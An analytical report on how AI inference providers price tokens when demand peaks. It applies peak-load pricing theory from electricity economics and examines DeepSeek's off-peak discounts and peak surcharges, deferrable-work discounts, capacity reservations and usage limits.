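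A better test compares a rented machine with sellers of similar small models. Olympio and colleagues use two token prices, 60 cents and 15 cents. If prompts and answers were both charged at the same price, the GPU running Llama, which costs $6.98 an hour, would break even at about 4 requests a second at 60 cents or 17 at 15 cents. It can serve either load on time. But an organisation that rented the whole two-GPU machine and left the second GPU unused would need 8 or 34 requests a second to break even, and 34 may be too many for one GPU to serve within the latency limits.

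These calculations exclude the cost of the engineers who keep a rented machine running. Some organisations will rent anyway, to control response times or to keep their data in a particular place. On price alone, a seller with many customers has an advantage over a small buyer because it can keep its batches fuller.

### Do faster chips remove the penalty?

Suppose a new chip costs the same per hour and doubles the output each replica can produce at the promised speed. If the illustrative provider replaces its eight replicas with eight faster ones, it still pays $40 an hour to serve the same tokens, so its cost stays at 62 cents per million and its utilisation falls to 27%. It saves money only if it runs fewer replicas. Four would cover the peak and cut the cost to 31 cents per million. The full-load cost would also halve, to about 17 cents, so the provider would still pay 1.85 times as much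 per token as it would if its machines were full.

Better software has the same effect. In Patil's tests, moving Qwen from 16-bit to 8-bit precision cut its cost at full load from 36 to 21 cents. The cost at one request a second stayed at about $7.60, so it went from being 20.9 times the full-load cost to 36.3 times.

A faster chip can cost more per token when traffic is light. Patil repeated his tests on A100s, which are slower than H100s and cost $3.67 an hour. At full load, Llama cost 35 cents per million tokens on the A100 and 31 cents on the H100. At one request a second, it cost about $4.00 on the A100 and $7.60 on the H100, because the cost per token depended almost entirely on the price of the machine. Spreading a model over more chips has a similar drawback. Running Mixtral on four A100s instead of two raised its maximum output by a third and its cost per token at full load by half.

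The gains from new hardware can still be large. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that early samples of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack gave five times the performance per dollar of the GB200 rack when running DeepSeek R1. A provider with enough traffic to fill such racks could cut its cost per token by up to 80%. It would still have to size the new fleet for the busiest hours if its demand kept the same daily pattern.

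## Who should pay for the busiest hour?

A single average cost per token assigns the same cost to requests at noon and at midnight. In the two-period fleet described earlier, with 100 accelerators in use by day and 40 by night, the provider pays $6,000 a day for machines and about $50 for the extra electricity needed for 1,680 accelerator-hours of work. To break even with one price at all hours, it must charge $3.60 per accelerator-hour. But an extra accelerator-hour of work costs the provider about $5 by day and 3 cents at night.

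Peak-load pricing means charging more when demand fills capacity and less at other times. Economists developed it mainly for electricity, which is also expensive to store and needs equipment sized for the busiest hours. Marcel Boiteux, an economist at the state monopoly Électricité de France, published his theory of peak pricing in 1949. According to the Econometric Society's obituary, he put his ideas into practice in the 1950s by completely redesigning the company's tariffs. Steiner (1957) solved the pricing problem for two periods in *Peak Loads and Efficient Pricing*.

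### When only the day fills the fleet

The theory starts from the idea that customers should use a machine whenever the work is worth more to them than it costs to supply. Let b be the running cost of an accelerator-hour, here 3 cents. Let r be the shadow price of capacity, which is what one more accelerator would be worth for an hour in that period. The best prices are then

day price = b + r(day), night price = b + r(night).

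If some machines are idle in a period, another one would be worth nothing, so r is zero. When machines are fully used, r is positive. An extra accelerator costs $60 a day and is available for 12 daytime and 12 nighttime hours, so the provider should keep adding machines until

12 × r(day) + 12 × r(night) = $60, or r(day) + r(night) = $5.

In this fleet, 60 machines are idle at night, so r(night) is zero and r(day) is $5. Daytime customers pay $5.03 and nighttime customers pay 3 cents. The provider takes in $6,036 by day and $14 at night, which exactly covers its costs. For Zhu's medium-sized model, where an accelerator produces about 7.5 million tokens an hour at the promised speed, these prices work out to 67 cents per million output tokens by day and 0.4 cents at night.

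A night price this close to zero would be unusual for electricity from a fuel-burning power station. Telephone networks are a closer comparison. According to the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Peak Load Pricing*, business-hours demand determines the size of a phone network, and carrying off-peak traffic generally costs almost nothing.

Boiteux (2015), in *La vente au coût marginal*, a reprint of a 1956 article, argues that prices based on marginal cost can pay for equipment. He says the common objection that they never can is based on confusing marginal cost with running cost. He uses the example of a power line. Sending one more kilowatt through a lightly loaded line wastes little energy, but the extra losses are large when the line is heavily loaded. A company with several lines should build another as long as the reduction in losses is worth more than the line's fixed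 cost. When the company has built as many lines as it should, marginal-cost prices exactly pay for the last one. They bring in too little if it has too many lines, and more than enough if it has too few.

The same holds for accelerators. If the provider had bought 120 machines for a daytime demand of 100, some would be idle at all hours. At prices of 3 cents, it would then take in about $50 a day against costs of $7,250. Boiteux's solution is to base tariffs on the costs of a company whose equipment fits its demand, and to keep them stable while the real company has too much or too little equipment.

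A replica also resembles Boiteux's power line in that each added request slows the others before the replica is full. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) calls this a congestion externality, meaning that one customer slows others down without paying for it. Two requests with the same number of tokens can cause very different delays depending on when they arrive, but under a flat price per token customers pay the same for both. This is an argument for raising the price gradually as a fleet fills, rather than from 3 cents to $5.03 all at once when the last machine becomes busy.

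### When cheap nights create a new peak

So far we have assumed that customers don't change their hours in response to price. Suppose instead that the $5 gap leads them to move 35 accelerators' worth of work from day to night. Daytime use falls to 65 and nighttime use rises to 75. Night is now the peak, but nighttime customers pay nothing toward capacity. Although the provider needs only 75 machines, it loses $600 a day because the remaining daytime use doesn't bring in enough to pay for them.

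Reversing the two prices would send the work back to the day. The solution is to split the capacity charge between day and night so that demand in each period fills the same 70 accelerators. If the amount of work that moves is proportional to the price gap, moving 30 accelerators' worth takes a gap of about $4.29. The two capacity charges must add up to $5, so they are $4.64 by day and 36 cents at night.

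| Pricing (illustrative, per accelerator-hour) | Day price | Night price | Use by day | Use at night | Provider's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price at all hours | $3.60 | $3.60 | 100 | 40 | $0 |
| Day pays for capacity, nobody moves | $5.03 | $0.03 | 100 | 40 | $0 |
| Day pays for capacity, 35 move | $5.03 | $0.03 | 65 | 75 | −$600 |
| Shared capacity charge, 30 move | $4.67 | $0.39 | 70 | 70 | $0 |

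Economists call the second row a firm peak and the last a shifting peak. In the last row, day and night use the same number of machines, but daytime customers still pay 93% of the capacity charge. This split depends on how strongly customers prefer each period, so to calculate it a provider must know how customers respond to prices as well as its own costs. If the full $5 gap moved fewer than 30 accelerators' worth of work, the day would remain the peak and daytime customers should pay the whole charge.

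Électricité de France took into account that customers respond to prices. In *L'orientation rationnelle des consommations d'énergie électrique par la tarification*, a report first presented in 1962, Boiteux (2015) considers a company that suddenly replaces one price with hourly prices based on its current costs. The price at the peak would be extremely high, customers would adjust their schedules slightly, and a new peak would appear half an hour earlier or later. A company should therefore set prices from the costs it expects after customers have responded. In some countries, cheap night rates in the 1960s and 1970s led so many households to install electric heating that demand peaked on cold winter nights.

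Everyone can be better off when some customers are willing to move their work to off-peak hours. *Some Simple Analytics of Peak-Load Pricing* (Bergstrom and Mackie-Mason, 1991) shows that for a utility with a fixed rate of return, peak-load pricing can plausibly lower both the peak and off-peak prices. The same can happen with the two-period fleet. If a $1 gap between day and night prices were enough to move 30 accelerators' worth of work to the night, the fleet would need 70 machines instead of 100. The day price would then be $3.03 and the night price $2.03, both below the flat price of $3.60.

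### Do the busiest hours have to pay for everything?

A short peak can make the price in the busiest hours look unreasonably high. Suppose a provider needs 40 accelerators for eight night hours, 70 for 12 ordinary hours and 100 for the four busiest hours. If it holds 100 machines all day, 30 of them are needed only in the busiest hours. Customers in those four hours have to pay the full daily cost of $60 for each of these machines, or $15 an hour.

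The provider could instead hold 70 machines and rent 30 more for the four busiest hours. If hourly rental costs 2.6 times as much as a long reservation, as in the Amazon prices quoted earlier, each rented machine costs about $6.54 an hour, and the whole fleet costs about $4,985 a day instead of $6,000, leaving out electricity. One more accelerator's worth of work in the busiest hours then costs $6.54 an hour, because the provider can rent another machine. The same amount of extra work in the ordinary hours requires reserving another machine for $60 a day, but the provider can then rent one fewer at the peak, which saves $26.18. The remaining $33.82, spread over the 12 ordinary hours, comes to $2.82 an hour.

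At these prices, customers in the four busiest hours pay 53% of the fleet's cost, those in the ordinary hours pay the other 47%, and those at night pay none of it. This assumes that the provider can always rent machines in the busiest hours, when other providers may want them too.

Research on electricity found similar results for companies that combine several types of power station. *Peak Load Pricing* (1979) studies plants whose running cost per unit falls at first as output rises, and concludes that off-peak users should rarely pay for capacity. The mixed fleet fits this conclusion if "off-peak" means the night, when reserved machines are idle. But a customer who avoids only the busiest four hours should still pay for part of the fleet.

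### Pricing work that can wait

With hourly prices, the customer decides when to run a job. A provider can instead promise to finish the job by a deadline and choose the hour itself. Zhu works out what such a provider should charge when it sells interactive work at a fixed price and deferrable work at a price it can change every 15 minutes.

Zhu assumes that what customers would pay for a deferrable token varies evenly from zero up to the interactive price, π. Nobody would pay more than π, because they could then buy an immediate answer. If Λ is the number of tokens customers would take for free, then at a price p they buy Λ × (1 − p ÷ π). If each token costs the provider C, its profit is

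(p − C) × Λ × (1 − p ÷ π).

Raising the price earns more per token but loses buyers, and the two effects balance at

p = (π + C) ÷ 2.

The best price is therefore midway between the interactive price and the cost of the capacity, C. For work with a deadline, C is the cost in the cheapest period before the deadline, including electricity, the shadow price of capacity and a small charge for keeping the customer waiting. A customer who accepts a longer deadline gives the provider more periods to choose from, and the provider passes on half of any saving.

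When the fleet has spare capacity, C is only the cost of electricity, about 0.4 cents per million tokens for the medium model. Interactive tokens for that model sell for 80 cents per million, so the best price for deferrable tokens is 40.2 cents. This is almost exactly half the interactive price, which matches the discount large providers give for work they can finish within a day.

The match depends on the assumptions that demand falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the interactive price, and that the provider is the only seller. If no deferrable customer would pay more than half the interactive price, the same calculation would give a price of about 20 cents. Zhu finds that on a competitive exchange, the provider would sell at any price above C. When machines are idle, C would be 0.4 cents, the night price from the two-period fleet. In Zhu's model, then, nearly all of the 40 cents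 is a markup that the provider can charge because its customers have no other seller. Real providers have competitors, so their half-price discounts may have other explanations, such as being easy to advertise.

When demand fills the fleet, C rises. Zhu calculates prices for an average Monday on which deferrable work has to run within the same period. Capacity was scarce for only four evening hours, and at the peak an extra accelerator was worth $1.51 an hour. At that value, a million deferrable tokens on the large model cost about 60 cents. With an interactive price of $3.00, this cost raises the best deferrable price from about $1.50 to $1.80. An extra accelerator would earn at most about $6 over the four hours, a tenth of its daily cost, so the provider would not buy one just to sell more deferrable work.

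Prices also rise for models whose demand has not changed, because all the models share the fleet. When Zhu raised interactive demand for the large model by half at the peak hour, the deferrable prices of the other two models went up by 31%.

Longer deadlines reduce these increases. On a day when deferrable demand was 30% above average, the medium model's peak price was 78% of the interactive price with a 15-minute deadline, 68% with one hour and 53% with four hours. Deadlines also avoid the new peak that Boiteux warned about. If prices fall at midnight, thousands of customers may start their jobs then, but a provider that queues the jobs can spread them over the night.

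### How much does a changing price earn?

Zhu tested the rule in the simulation described earlier of three models sharing 512 accelerators, over one week and with 20 random variations of demand. In the comparison case, the provider sold deferrable work at half price, accepted only as much as it expected to finish on time, and never moved accelerators between models. In the other case, software changed deferrable prices and moved accelerators every 15 minutes.

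| Policy (simulated) | Weekly profit | Gain over fixed half price |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed half price, fixed machines | $344,100 | – |
| Changing prices only | $353,400 | 2.7% |
| Moving machines only | $361,900 | 5.2% |
| Both | $369,800 | 7.4% |
| Both, with perfect forecasts | $371,800 | 8.0% |

Two unusual events account for much of the overall 7.4% gain in profit. On Wednesday, when the launch doubled demand for the large model, the software raised profit by 38.4%. On Friday, when the grid operator ordered the site to cut its power for two hours, the gain was also 7.4%. On the five ordinary days the gain was only 2.5%, and changing prices alone produced 2.4%.

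Prices helped little during the launch because interactive customers needed more replicas of the large model. Charging more for deferrable work freed space on the existing replicas but did not add new ones. With fixed machines, changing prices did not affect how far the provider fell short of interactive demand.

The fleet, models, prices and events are illustrative, and only the shape of daily demand comes from a real marketplace. More than half of the $25,600 weekly gain comes from avoiding the assumed penalty of five times the price for each lost interactive token. The percentages also depend on leaving the accelerators' cost out of profit. At $2.50 an hour each, the accelerators would cost about $215,000 a week, and subtracting that would make the same gain about 20% of profit.

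Customers with deferrable work also benefited in the simulation. They paid more in busy hours, but the provider completed 526 billion of their tokens instead of 495 billion, and their total benefit after paying rose by 6.5%. Their average wait increased from 11 to 15 minutes, against a deadline of two hours. These results assume that buyers do not time their jobs to get lower prices.

The simulation does not test peak-load pricing for interactive users, whose price stays the same all week. It also compares changing prices with a half-price discount, which already encourages customers to wait. The 2.5% therefore measures a provider's gain from refining that discount, and the gain from introducing a discount in the first place could be much larger.

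### The case for one price at all hours

A fixed price costs a provider little when it has spare capacity. Suppose customers would take 100 million deferrable tokens for free, the interactive price is 80 cents per million, and serving a million deferrable tokens costs 8 cents. Zhu's rule gives a price of 44 cents. If the provider charges 40 cents instead, it sells more tokens and loses about 1% of its profit. But if it has room for only 30 million tokens, it could sell them all at 56 cents. Charging 40 cents would then lose it a third of its profit and force it to turn customers away. A provider whose fleet is rarely full can reasonably accept the small loss in exchange for a simple price.

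Flat prices make budgeting easier. A company that builds a product on a model can multiply its expected tokens by a single price, and it can offer its own customers a fixed price. If the token price depended on the hour, the company would also have to forecast when people will use the product. Boiteux insisted that a tariff must be simple enough for the public to understand. In the French electricity tariff for large users, he and his colleagues limited the energy prices to five: day and night in summer, and day, night and peak hours in winter. Customers also paid a fixed charge for the maximum power they could draw.

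Boiteux thought hourly prices unsuitable for small households because special meters and more complicated bills would cost too much. The cost of metering matters little for tokens, since a provider's computers can record the time of every request at almost no cost, but a complicated bill would still be just as hard to read.

Many customers also cannot shift their work. Boiteux gave the example of a factory where machines assist the workers. It could not close by day and operate only at night, but an electric furnace could run harder at night. Whether a customer should shift its work depends on what it would lose by waiting. In the two-period fleet, moving work from day to night saves $5 per accelerator-hour, or 67 cents per million output tokens on the medium model. For a 400-token answer, the saving is less than three hundredths of a cent, and hardly anyone would wait until night for that.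 A company with ten billion tokens of documents to process, however, would save $6,700.

A peak price for chat would therefore do little to change when people chat. If it didn't reduce how much they chat either, the provider would need just as many machines, and the price would only change who pays for them. The potential hardware savings come mainly from large, flexible jobs, which a provider can attract with a discount while keeping its interactive prices flat.

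Competition could preserve a flat price or undermine it. A provider that raised its daytime price might lose customers to a rival with a flat price. But the rival would then attract mostly daytime users, who in the two-period example cost $5.03 an hour to serve and pay $3.60. Nighttime users would leave for the provider that charged them less. A flat price is more likely to last if customers do not compare prices by the hour, or if they choose a provider for its models.

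Flat electricity prices have survived even though economists have advised against them for decades. Borenstein and Holland (2005) observe in *On the Efficiency of Competitive Electricity Markets With Time-Invariant Retail Prices* that most customers did not pay prices that changed frequently with wholesale costs. Politics and history also affected which companies adopted the economists' theory. In *Le Tarif Vert Retrouve*, Chick (2002) asks why economists like Boiteux had more influence in France than their counterparts had in Britain. His explanations include how each government organised the industry, the influence of industrial and household customers, and France's early investments in hydroelectric and thermal power.

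### Is it fair to charge people for the hours they work?

At the flat price of $3.60, nighttime customers in the two-period fleet pay about $1,714 a day toward machines that the provider needs only because of daytime demand. An article in Resources, an environmental-policy magazine, supports peak-load pricing as perhaps the best way to charge capacity costs to the people who cause them. By this standard of fairness, customers who avoid the busy hours should not subsidise those who don't.

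If the provider switched from $3.60 to the two-period prices, however, customers who do more than 71% of their work by day would pay more and the rest would pay less. In *Wealth Transfers from Implementing Real-Time Retail Electricity Pricing*, Borenstein (2005) found that moving 636 businesses in southern California from a flat rate to hourly prices would have shifted significant amounts of money between them. The shifts were smaller when he started from the simple peak and off-peak rates the businesses already paid. He expected customers with large losses to oppose hourly prices unless they received some compensation. In a study of electricity pricing in Ohio, Czamanski (1977) recommended eventually adopting time-of-day prices, but warned that pure marginal-cost prices might be unfair if they seriously disrupted the existing division of costs, such as that between cities and rural areas.

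People also have limited control over when they work. If Chutes charged more in its busiest hours, which overlap with the American working day, a company in Tokyo would pay less than one in New York for the same work at the same local time. The Tokyo company causes less hardware spending, but neither company chose its location based on token prices.

Another objection is that nighttime users benefit from machines that others pay for. Economists usually answer that charging them more would discourage work that costs almost nothing to do. But if nighttime customers in the two-period fleet would stay at a price of $1 an hour, they would contribute $466 a day, enough to lower the daytime price by 39 cents. Zhu's midway price has a similar effect, because customers with deferrable work pay far more than the cost of electricity to use idle machines. Boiteux considered it an open question whether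 a company should charge two customers different prices for service that costs the same to provide, based on how much each needs it.

Charging for speed avoids some of the unfairness of charging by time of day. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) treats inference as a service with a promised delivery time, so customers pay according to how soon they need an answer. An office worker in New York who can wait until evening would pay the same low price as one in Tokyo. Because customers choose the speed they pay for, the provider does not have to guess how urgent their work is. People who need answers immediately still pay more, including those who can least afford to, such as a small clinic that uses a model while patients are waiting.

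## What do providers charge for quiet hours and for waiting?

Providers have four ways to deal with busy hours. They can charge more at certain times of day, give a discount to customers who accept a later answer, sell a guaranteed amount of capacity for a fixed fee, or limit how much each customer uses.

| Instrument | What the customer gets | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Prices by the clock | A lower price at hours the provider names | Moves work whose timing customers control, and makes busy-hour users pay more towards the machines |
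| Discount for delay | A lower price for a later answer | Lets the provider choose the hour and run larger batches |
| Charge for reserved capacity | A guaranteed rate of tokens | Makes the customer pay for idle hours, and tells the provider in advance how much to hold |
| Usage limit | Access up to a ceiling | Holds demand down when there are too few machines |

### DeepSeek's night discount of 2025

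DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has twice varied its prices by time of day. It first did so in February 2025, when demand for its new R1 model strained its servers. According to BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025), the company had just resumed selling credit for its API, which other companies' programs use to access its models, and had warned that capacity would be short during the day. It then offered its V3 model at half price and R1 at a quarter of the usual price from 00:30 to 08:30 Beijing time.

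The discount window fell in the middle of the night in China but ran from 8:30 am to 4:30 pm in California. The News' *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* reports that the window covered daytime in Europe and the United States, though in London it opened only at 4:30 pm. Many American customers could therefore get the discount without changing their hours.

A night discount can move existing work or bring in new work, but only moving existing work relieves the peak. A customer in Shanghai who moved a job from 3 pm to 3 am freed a machine when DeepSeek was busiest. A new customer in San Francisco brought in money from machines that might have been idle, but didn't reduce DeepSeek's load during the Chinese afternoon.

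The discounts ended at 16:00 UTC on 5 September 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *DeepSeek AI Pricing Changes* (2025), after a little more than six months. DeepSeek announced this along with new prices when it released V3.1. Its reason is unclear. V3.1 could answer directly or reason first, so it replaced both V3 and R1, and the company may have wanted a single price list. It may also have found a better use for its machines at night, such as training.

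### The peak prices of 2026

In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 models permanent, which set off a price war in China. A month later it announced a surcharge for busy hours. It planned to charge $1.77 per million output tokens at peak times for V4-Pro, the larger model, about twice the $0.87 it then charged (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares the plan to how cloud computing and electricity markets manage resources.

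The final prices were much higher. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports $3.96 for V4-Pro at peak and half that at other times. The new quiet-hour price of $1.98 was thus higher than the peak price planned in June. The prices took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August, which was midnight in Beijing. The smaller model, V4-Flash, followed the same pattern:

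| Dates in Beijing | Output price off-peak, per million tokens | Output price at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Until 16 August 2026 | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| From 17 August | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| From 10 September, for its successor V4.1-Flash | $0.60 | $1.20 |

DeepSeek correctly described off-peak prices as 50% lower than peak prices, but even the off-peak price of V4-Flash went up. In August it rose to 2.4 times the old flat price, and the peak price rose to 4.7 times the flat price.

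DeepSeek's peak hours run from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. At first they applied every day. From Sunday 23 August, the company charged off-peak prices all weekend, according to *DeepSeek“周末打折”？* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Customers therefore paid peak rates on only one weekend day, Saturday 22 August. DeepSeek's price page, *Models & Pricing*, lists peak hours only for Monday to Friday.

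That left Chinese customers unsure which rates applied around long holidays, because China makes up for the time off by turning some weekend days into working days. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek摊牌了，中秋国庆十天全半价* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that DeepSeek said on 20 September that make-up working days count as weekends and that public holidays are off-peak too.

In an ordinary week, peak prices apply for 35 of 168 hours, or 21% of the time. A customer who used V4-Flash evenly through the week would have paid the same average price as before if DeepSeek had charged about 23 cents off-peak and 46 cents at peak. The company charged 2.8 times those amounts, so most of the August change was a price rise at all hours. That rise could reduce total demand but gave customers no reason to wait until evening.

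DeepSeek said it made the change to allocate resources more reasonably. In *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, the think-tank founder Wang Chao suggests that large-scale use of the finished V4 models could have made the service worse for users, and that higher prices were one way to protect it. As another possible motive, Rai mentions that DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public.

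### What did the September cut change?

DeepSeek (2026) says that V4.1-Flash's key-value cache needs a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory that the previous generation's did, and that the company is passing the savings on to customers. Input prices fell more than output prices, which matters a great deal for coding agents because they mostly reread text.

The median call in the TraceLab study of coding agents had 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and 214 written. A thousand such calls would have cost the following in yuan at DeepSeek, if every cached token also counted as cached there. The old prices come from the Beijing newspaper's article, the August prices from TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026), and the September prices from a financial news bulletin, 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026).

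| Flash prices in force | 1,000 calls off-peak (calculated) | 1,000 calls at peak (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 August | ¥3.68 | ¥3.68 |
| From 17 August | ¥8.23 | ¥16.45 |
| From 10 September | ¥4.11 | ¥8.22 |

For this kind of work, the September off-peak price was only 12% above the old flat price. By then DeepSeek was charging roughly what it had proposed for it in June, with the old price in quiet hours and about double that in busy ones. But for work that produces long answers from short prompts, even quiet hours cost about twice as much as before.

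Moving a thousand calls out of peak hours saves ¥4.11, or about 60 US cents, so here too only customers with very large automated jobs have much reason to wait.

### Do the hours fit the demand?

The 2025 discount applied for 56 hours a week, during the part of the night when demand was lowest. The 2026 tariff instead charges more during the busiest 35 hours of the week and less at all other times. Delaying a job from 3 pm to 7 pm would have saved nothing in 2025 but now halves its price. Far more work can wait four hours than can wait until after midnight, so the newer tariff should lower an afternoon peak more.

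DeepSeek's pricing also treats all the cheap hours alike. At the Chinese router described earlier, requests stayed fairly high in the evening and were lowest between 6 and 8 am. If DeepSeek's demand follows the same pattern, work that moves to 8 pm may reach a fleet that is still quite busy. Software that holds jobs for the lower price will also release them all at noon, when the two-hour lunch break begins, creating the new peak that Boiteux warned about. DeepSeek could limit that peak by charging a third price.

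DeepSeek charges customers abroad according to Beijing time. paddo (2026) points out in *The Token Price Became a Timetable* that North American offices pay the low price all day, while European ones pay the peak price in the morning. In Brisbane, where paddo works, peak prices run from 11 am to 2 pm and from 4 to 8 pm. This makes sense for DeepSeek if it serves everyone from one fleet that Chinese demand fills, because 10 am in New York is late at night in Beijing.

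APIYI (2026), a reseller of model access, said it would charge its customers the peak rate for both DeepSeek V4 models at all hours. If APIYI pays DeepSeek's list price, it keeps an extra 66 cents on every million V4-Flash output tokens it sells off-peak. Its customers get a predictable bill but save nothing by moving their work to off-peak hours.

### Discounts for waiting

Providers sell work that can wait mainly through batch interfaces. The customer submits a file of requests and gets the answers by a deadline, usually a day later. The major providers charge half the standard price for this. Some providers also sell a flex service, which answers in the ordinary way but may be slow or unavailable when machines are busy, and a priority service, which costs more than the standard one.

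On 31 October 2026, Zhu surveyed what providers on a large model router charged for requests sent in quiet hours and for requests that could wait. He compared each price with the same provider's standard price for the same model.

| Service | Median price relative to standard | What happens when machines are short |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.50 | Work waits in a queue, and rate limits restrict how much customers can submit |
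| Flex | 0.50 | Answers slow down or the service is unavailable |
| Priority | 2.00 | Depends on the provider; Microsoft's may fall back to standard service |

These are medians, so individual services can charge more or less.

Batch and flex have the same median price but different drawbacks. A batch customer is almost certain to get an answer by tomorrow but can't count on getting it within the next minute. Flex usually returns an answer soon, but sometimes the request fails and the customer has to try again. Batch suits a job like summarizing a million documents overnight. Flex is better for an agent that needs each answer before it can ask the next question, because a long task would take weeks if every step took a day.

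The half-price discount for deferrable work also reflects more than the hour at which the work runs. On Zhu's medium model, the discount saves the customer 40 cents per million tokens. Deferrable work can run in larger batches, which account for 11 cents of that saving. The other 29 cents must come from using machines that would otherwise be idle or from the provider's margin. Off-peak pricing can't capture the saving from larger batches, because off-peak customers still expect an immediate answer.

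In the same model, raising the promised speed from 50 to 75 tokens a second doubles the provider's cost per token. A priority service that charges double and guarantees such a speed may therefore earn little extra profit. A service that only moves a customer to the front of the queue costs the provider almost nothing in quiet hours, when there is no queue.

Smaller providers offer more gradual discounts for waiting. Doubleword, which mainly sells batch processing, listed output from the July version of V4-Flash at 18 cents per million tokens in real time, though real-time access was limited. The price fell by about a fifth, to 14 cents, for an asynchronous service with a short wait, and by half, to 9 cents, for results within 24 hours.

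Zhu's main criticism of these discounts is that they stay the same when machines are full, so providers have to make customers queue. A customer who would pay 70% of the standard price to finish tonight then waits behind one who would pay only 50%.

### Renting machines that the owner can take back

Since 2009, when spot instances appeared, cloud companies have sold computing power at prices that change with supply. A spot instance is a rented machine that the owner can reclaim at short notice, which is called preemptible rental. Zhu notes that the early prices did not always come from an open market, as Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues found, and that Amazon later replaced its bidding system with smoother prices.

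Preemptible rental lets the owner of idle machines rent them out and take them back at the next peak. The renter bears the risk of losing unfinished work. A scientific calculation that runs for days can lose hours of work unless the program regularly saves its progress. A language-model request is much easier to interrupt. At 50 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes eight seconds to write, so stopping it loses at most eight seconds of writing plus the work of reading the prompt.

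A company that rents a preemptible machine has to load a model before it can produce anything. If loading takes five minutes, the renter loses a twelfth of what it paid for when the owner reclaims the machine after an hour, and half when the owner reclaims it after ten minutes. A provider that sells interruptible tokens instead of machines avoids most of this waste, because the model is already loaded and the provider only has to change which requests enter the batch.

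### Paying for capacity whether or not it is used

Under a reserved-throughput contract, a customer pays a fixed fee for the right to a certain number of tokens per minute or hour, even if it sends nothing. Anthropic's minimum-spend contracts, by contrast, let the customer spend the whole amount on busy afternoons.

Suppose a provider reserves one replica of Zhu's medium model for a customer at $8 an hour. The replica can produce 15 million tokens an hour, which would cost $12 at the usual price of 80 cents per million. The reservation is cheaper for a customer who uses more than two-thirds of that capacity.

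| Customer (illustrative) | Tokens a day | Cost by the token | Cost of the reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million tokens an hour, day and night | 288 million | $230 | $192 |
| 15 million tokens an hour for six office hours | 90 million | $72 | $192 |

The fee resembles the demand charge on a large electricity user's bill, which depends on the most power the user draws. Both give customers a reason to even out their use. An office that needs 30 million tokens an hour for six hours must reserve two replicas. If it could spread the same work over the whole day, it would need only one replica and save $192 a day. Once the office has paid the fee, further tokens up to the limit cost nothing, so it may as well run its evaluations and document processing at night.

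An electricity company usually bases the demand charge on a customer's measured draw. But a customer who reserves throughput has to choose the amount in advance, which helps the provider decide how many machines to hold. A customer who guesses too low has to cut back or buy the rest by the token, if the provider has spare capacity.

Neither charge necessarily falls on the customers who cause the peak. In the two-period fleet from earlier, a customer who is busiest at night doesn't add to the number of machines needed, but would pay the same for a 24-hour reservation as one who is busiest during the day. The provider could fix this by selling day and night reservations separately.

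Reservations also separate customers with steady demand, who gain from reserving, from those with short peaks, who are better off paying by the token. The illustrative provider averages 65 million tokens an hour and peaks at 100 million. If customers who steadily use 30 million an hour switch to reservations, the remaining customers average 35 million with a peak of 70 million, and their load factor falls from 65% to 50%. The provider needs no more machines, but its price per token now has to cover the cost of serving customers whose combined demand is more uneven. It also loses some of the benefit of pooling if it keeps reserved machines idle instead of letting other customers use them until they are needed.

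### Limits on use

When demand exceeds capacity because the price is too low or customers respond to it too slowly, the provider has to ration. DeepSeek took a drastic step in early 2025, when it suspended credit sales. Its September 2026 price page lists a milder measure, a limit of 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4-Flash and 500 for V4-Pro.

Such limits stop one customer from overloading the service but do little to control total demand. At 50 tokens a second each, 2,500 requests would need 125,000 tokens a second, as much as 30 replicas of Zhu's medium model can produce. Ten customers who all reached that limit at 3 pm would need 300 replicas, and the limit would not prevent this.

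Limits matter more for monthly subscriptions. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another request, so only the plan's allowance gives a reason to wait. An allowance that is the same at all hours discourages use at night as much as in the afternoon, even though an extra request at night costs the provider almost nothing. A provider can correct this by making requests use up the allowance faster in busy hours. If each token counted double at peak, a subscriber with an allowance of 10 million tokens could use 5 million at peak or 10 million off-peak, the same two-to-one ratio as in DeepSeek's prices.

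Rationing applies regardless of how much a request is worth, so a limit may cut off a lawyer an hour before a deadline while somebody else keeps using the model for fun. But a provider that caps requests knows the most it will have to serve, whereas one that raises its price has to guess how customers will react.

### Have customers moved their work?

DeepSeek has stated the aims of its off-peak and peak pricing, but there is little public evidence of the effects. In February 2025 the company said it wanted to encourage customers to use the quiet period, according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Slashes API Call Prices by Up to 75% During Off-Peak Hours* (2025). In its August 2026 notice, quoted in PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels*, it wrote of "encouraging users to schedule their tasks based on actual usage." In September it wrote that its peak pricing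 "continues to balance demand", but gave no figures.

DeepSeek's later decisions offer some indirect evidence. It kept the two-to-one ratio when it cut prices in September, which it probably would not have done if the scheme had driven away customers without easing the afternoon load. It also stopped charging peak prices on weekends after one Saturday, which suggests that its machines had spare capacity on weekends or that customers complained.

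The blog post by paddo repeats a claim that after OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by 80%, use rose about 14-fold and revenue rose 34%. These numbers don't match, because 14 times as many tokens at a fifth of the price would bring in 2.8 times the revenue. A shift towards cheaper kinds of token, such as cached input, might explain part of the gap. Because the price fell at all hours, the figures don't show whether customers would move a job from 3 pm to 7 pm to get a lower price.

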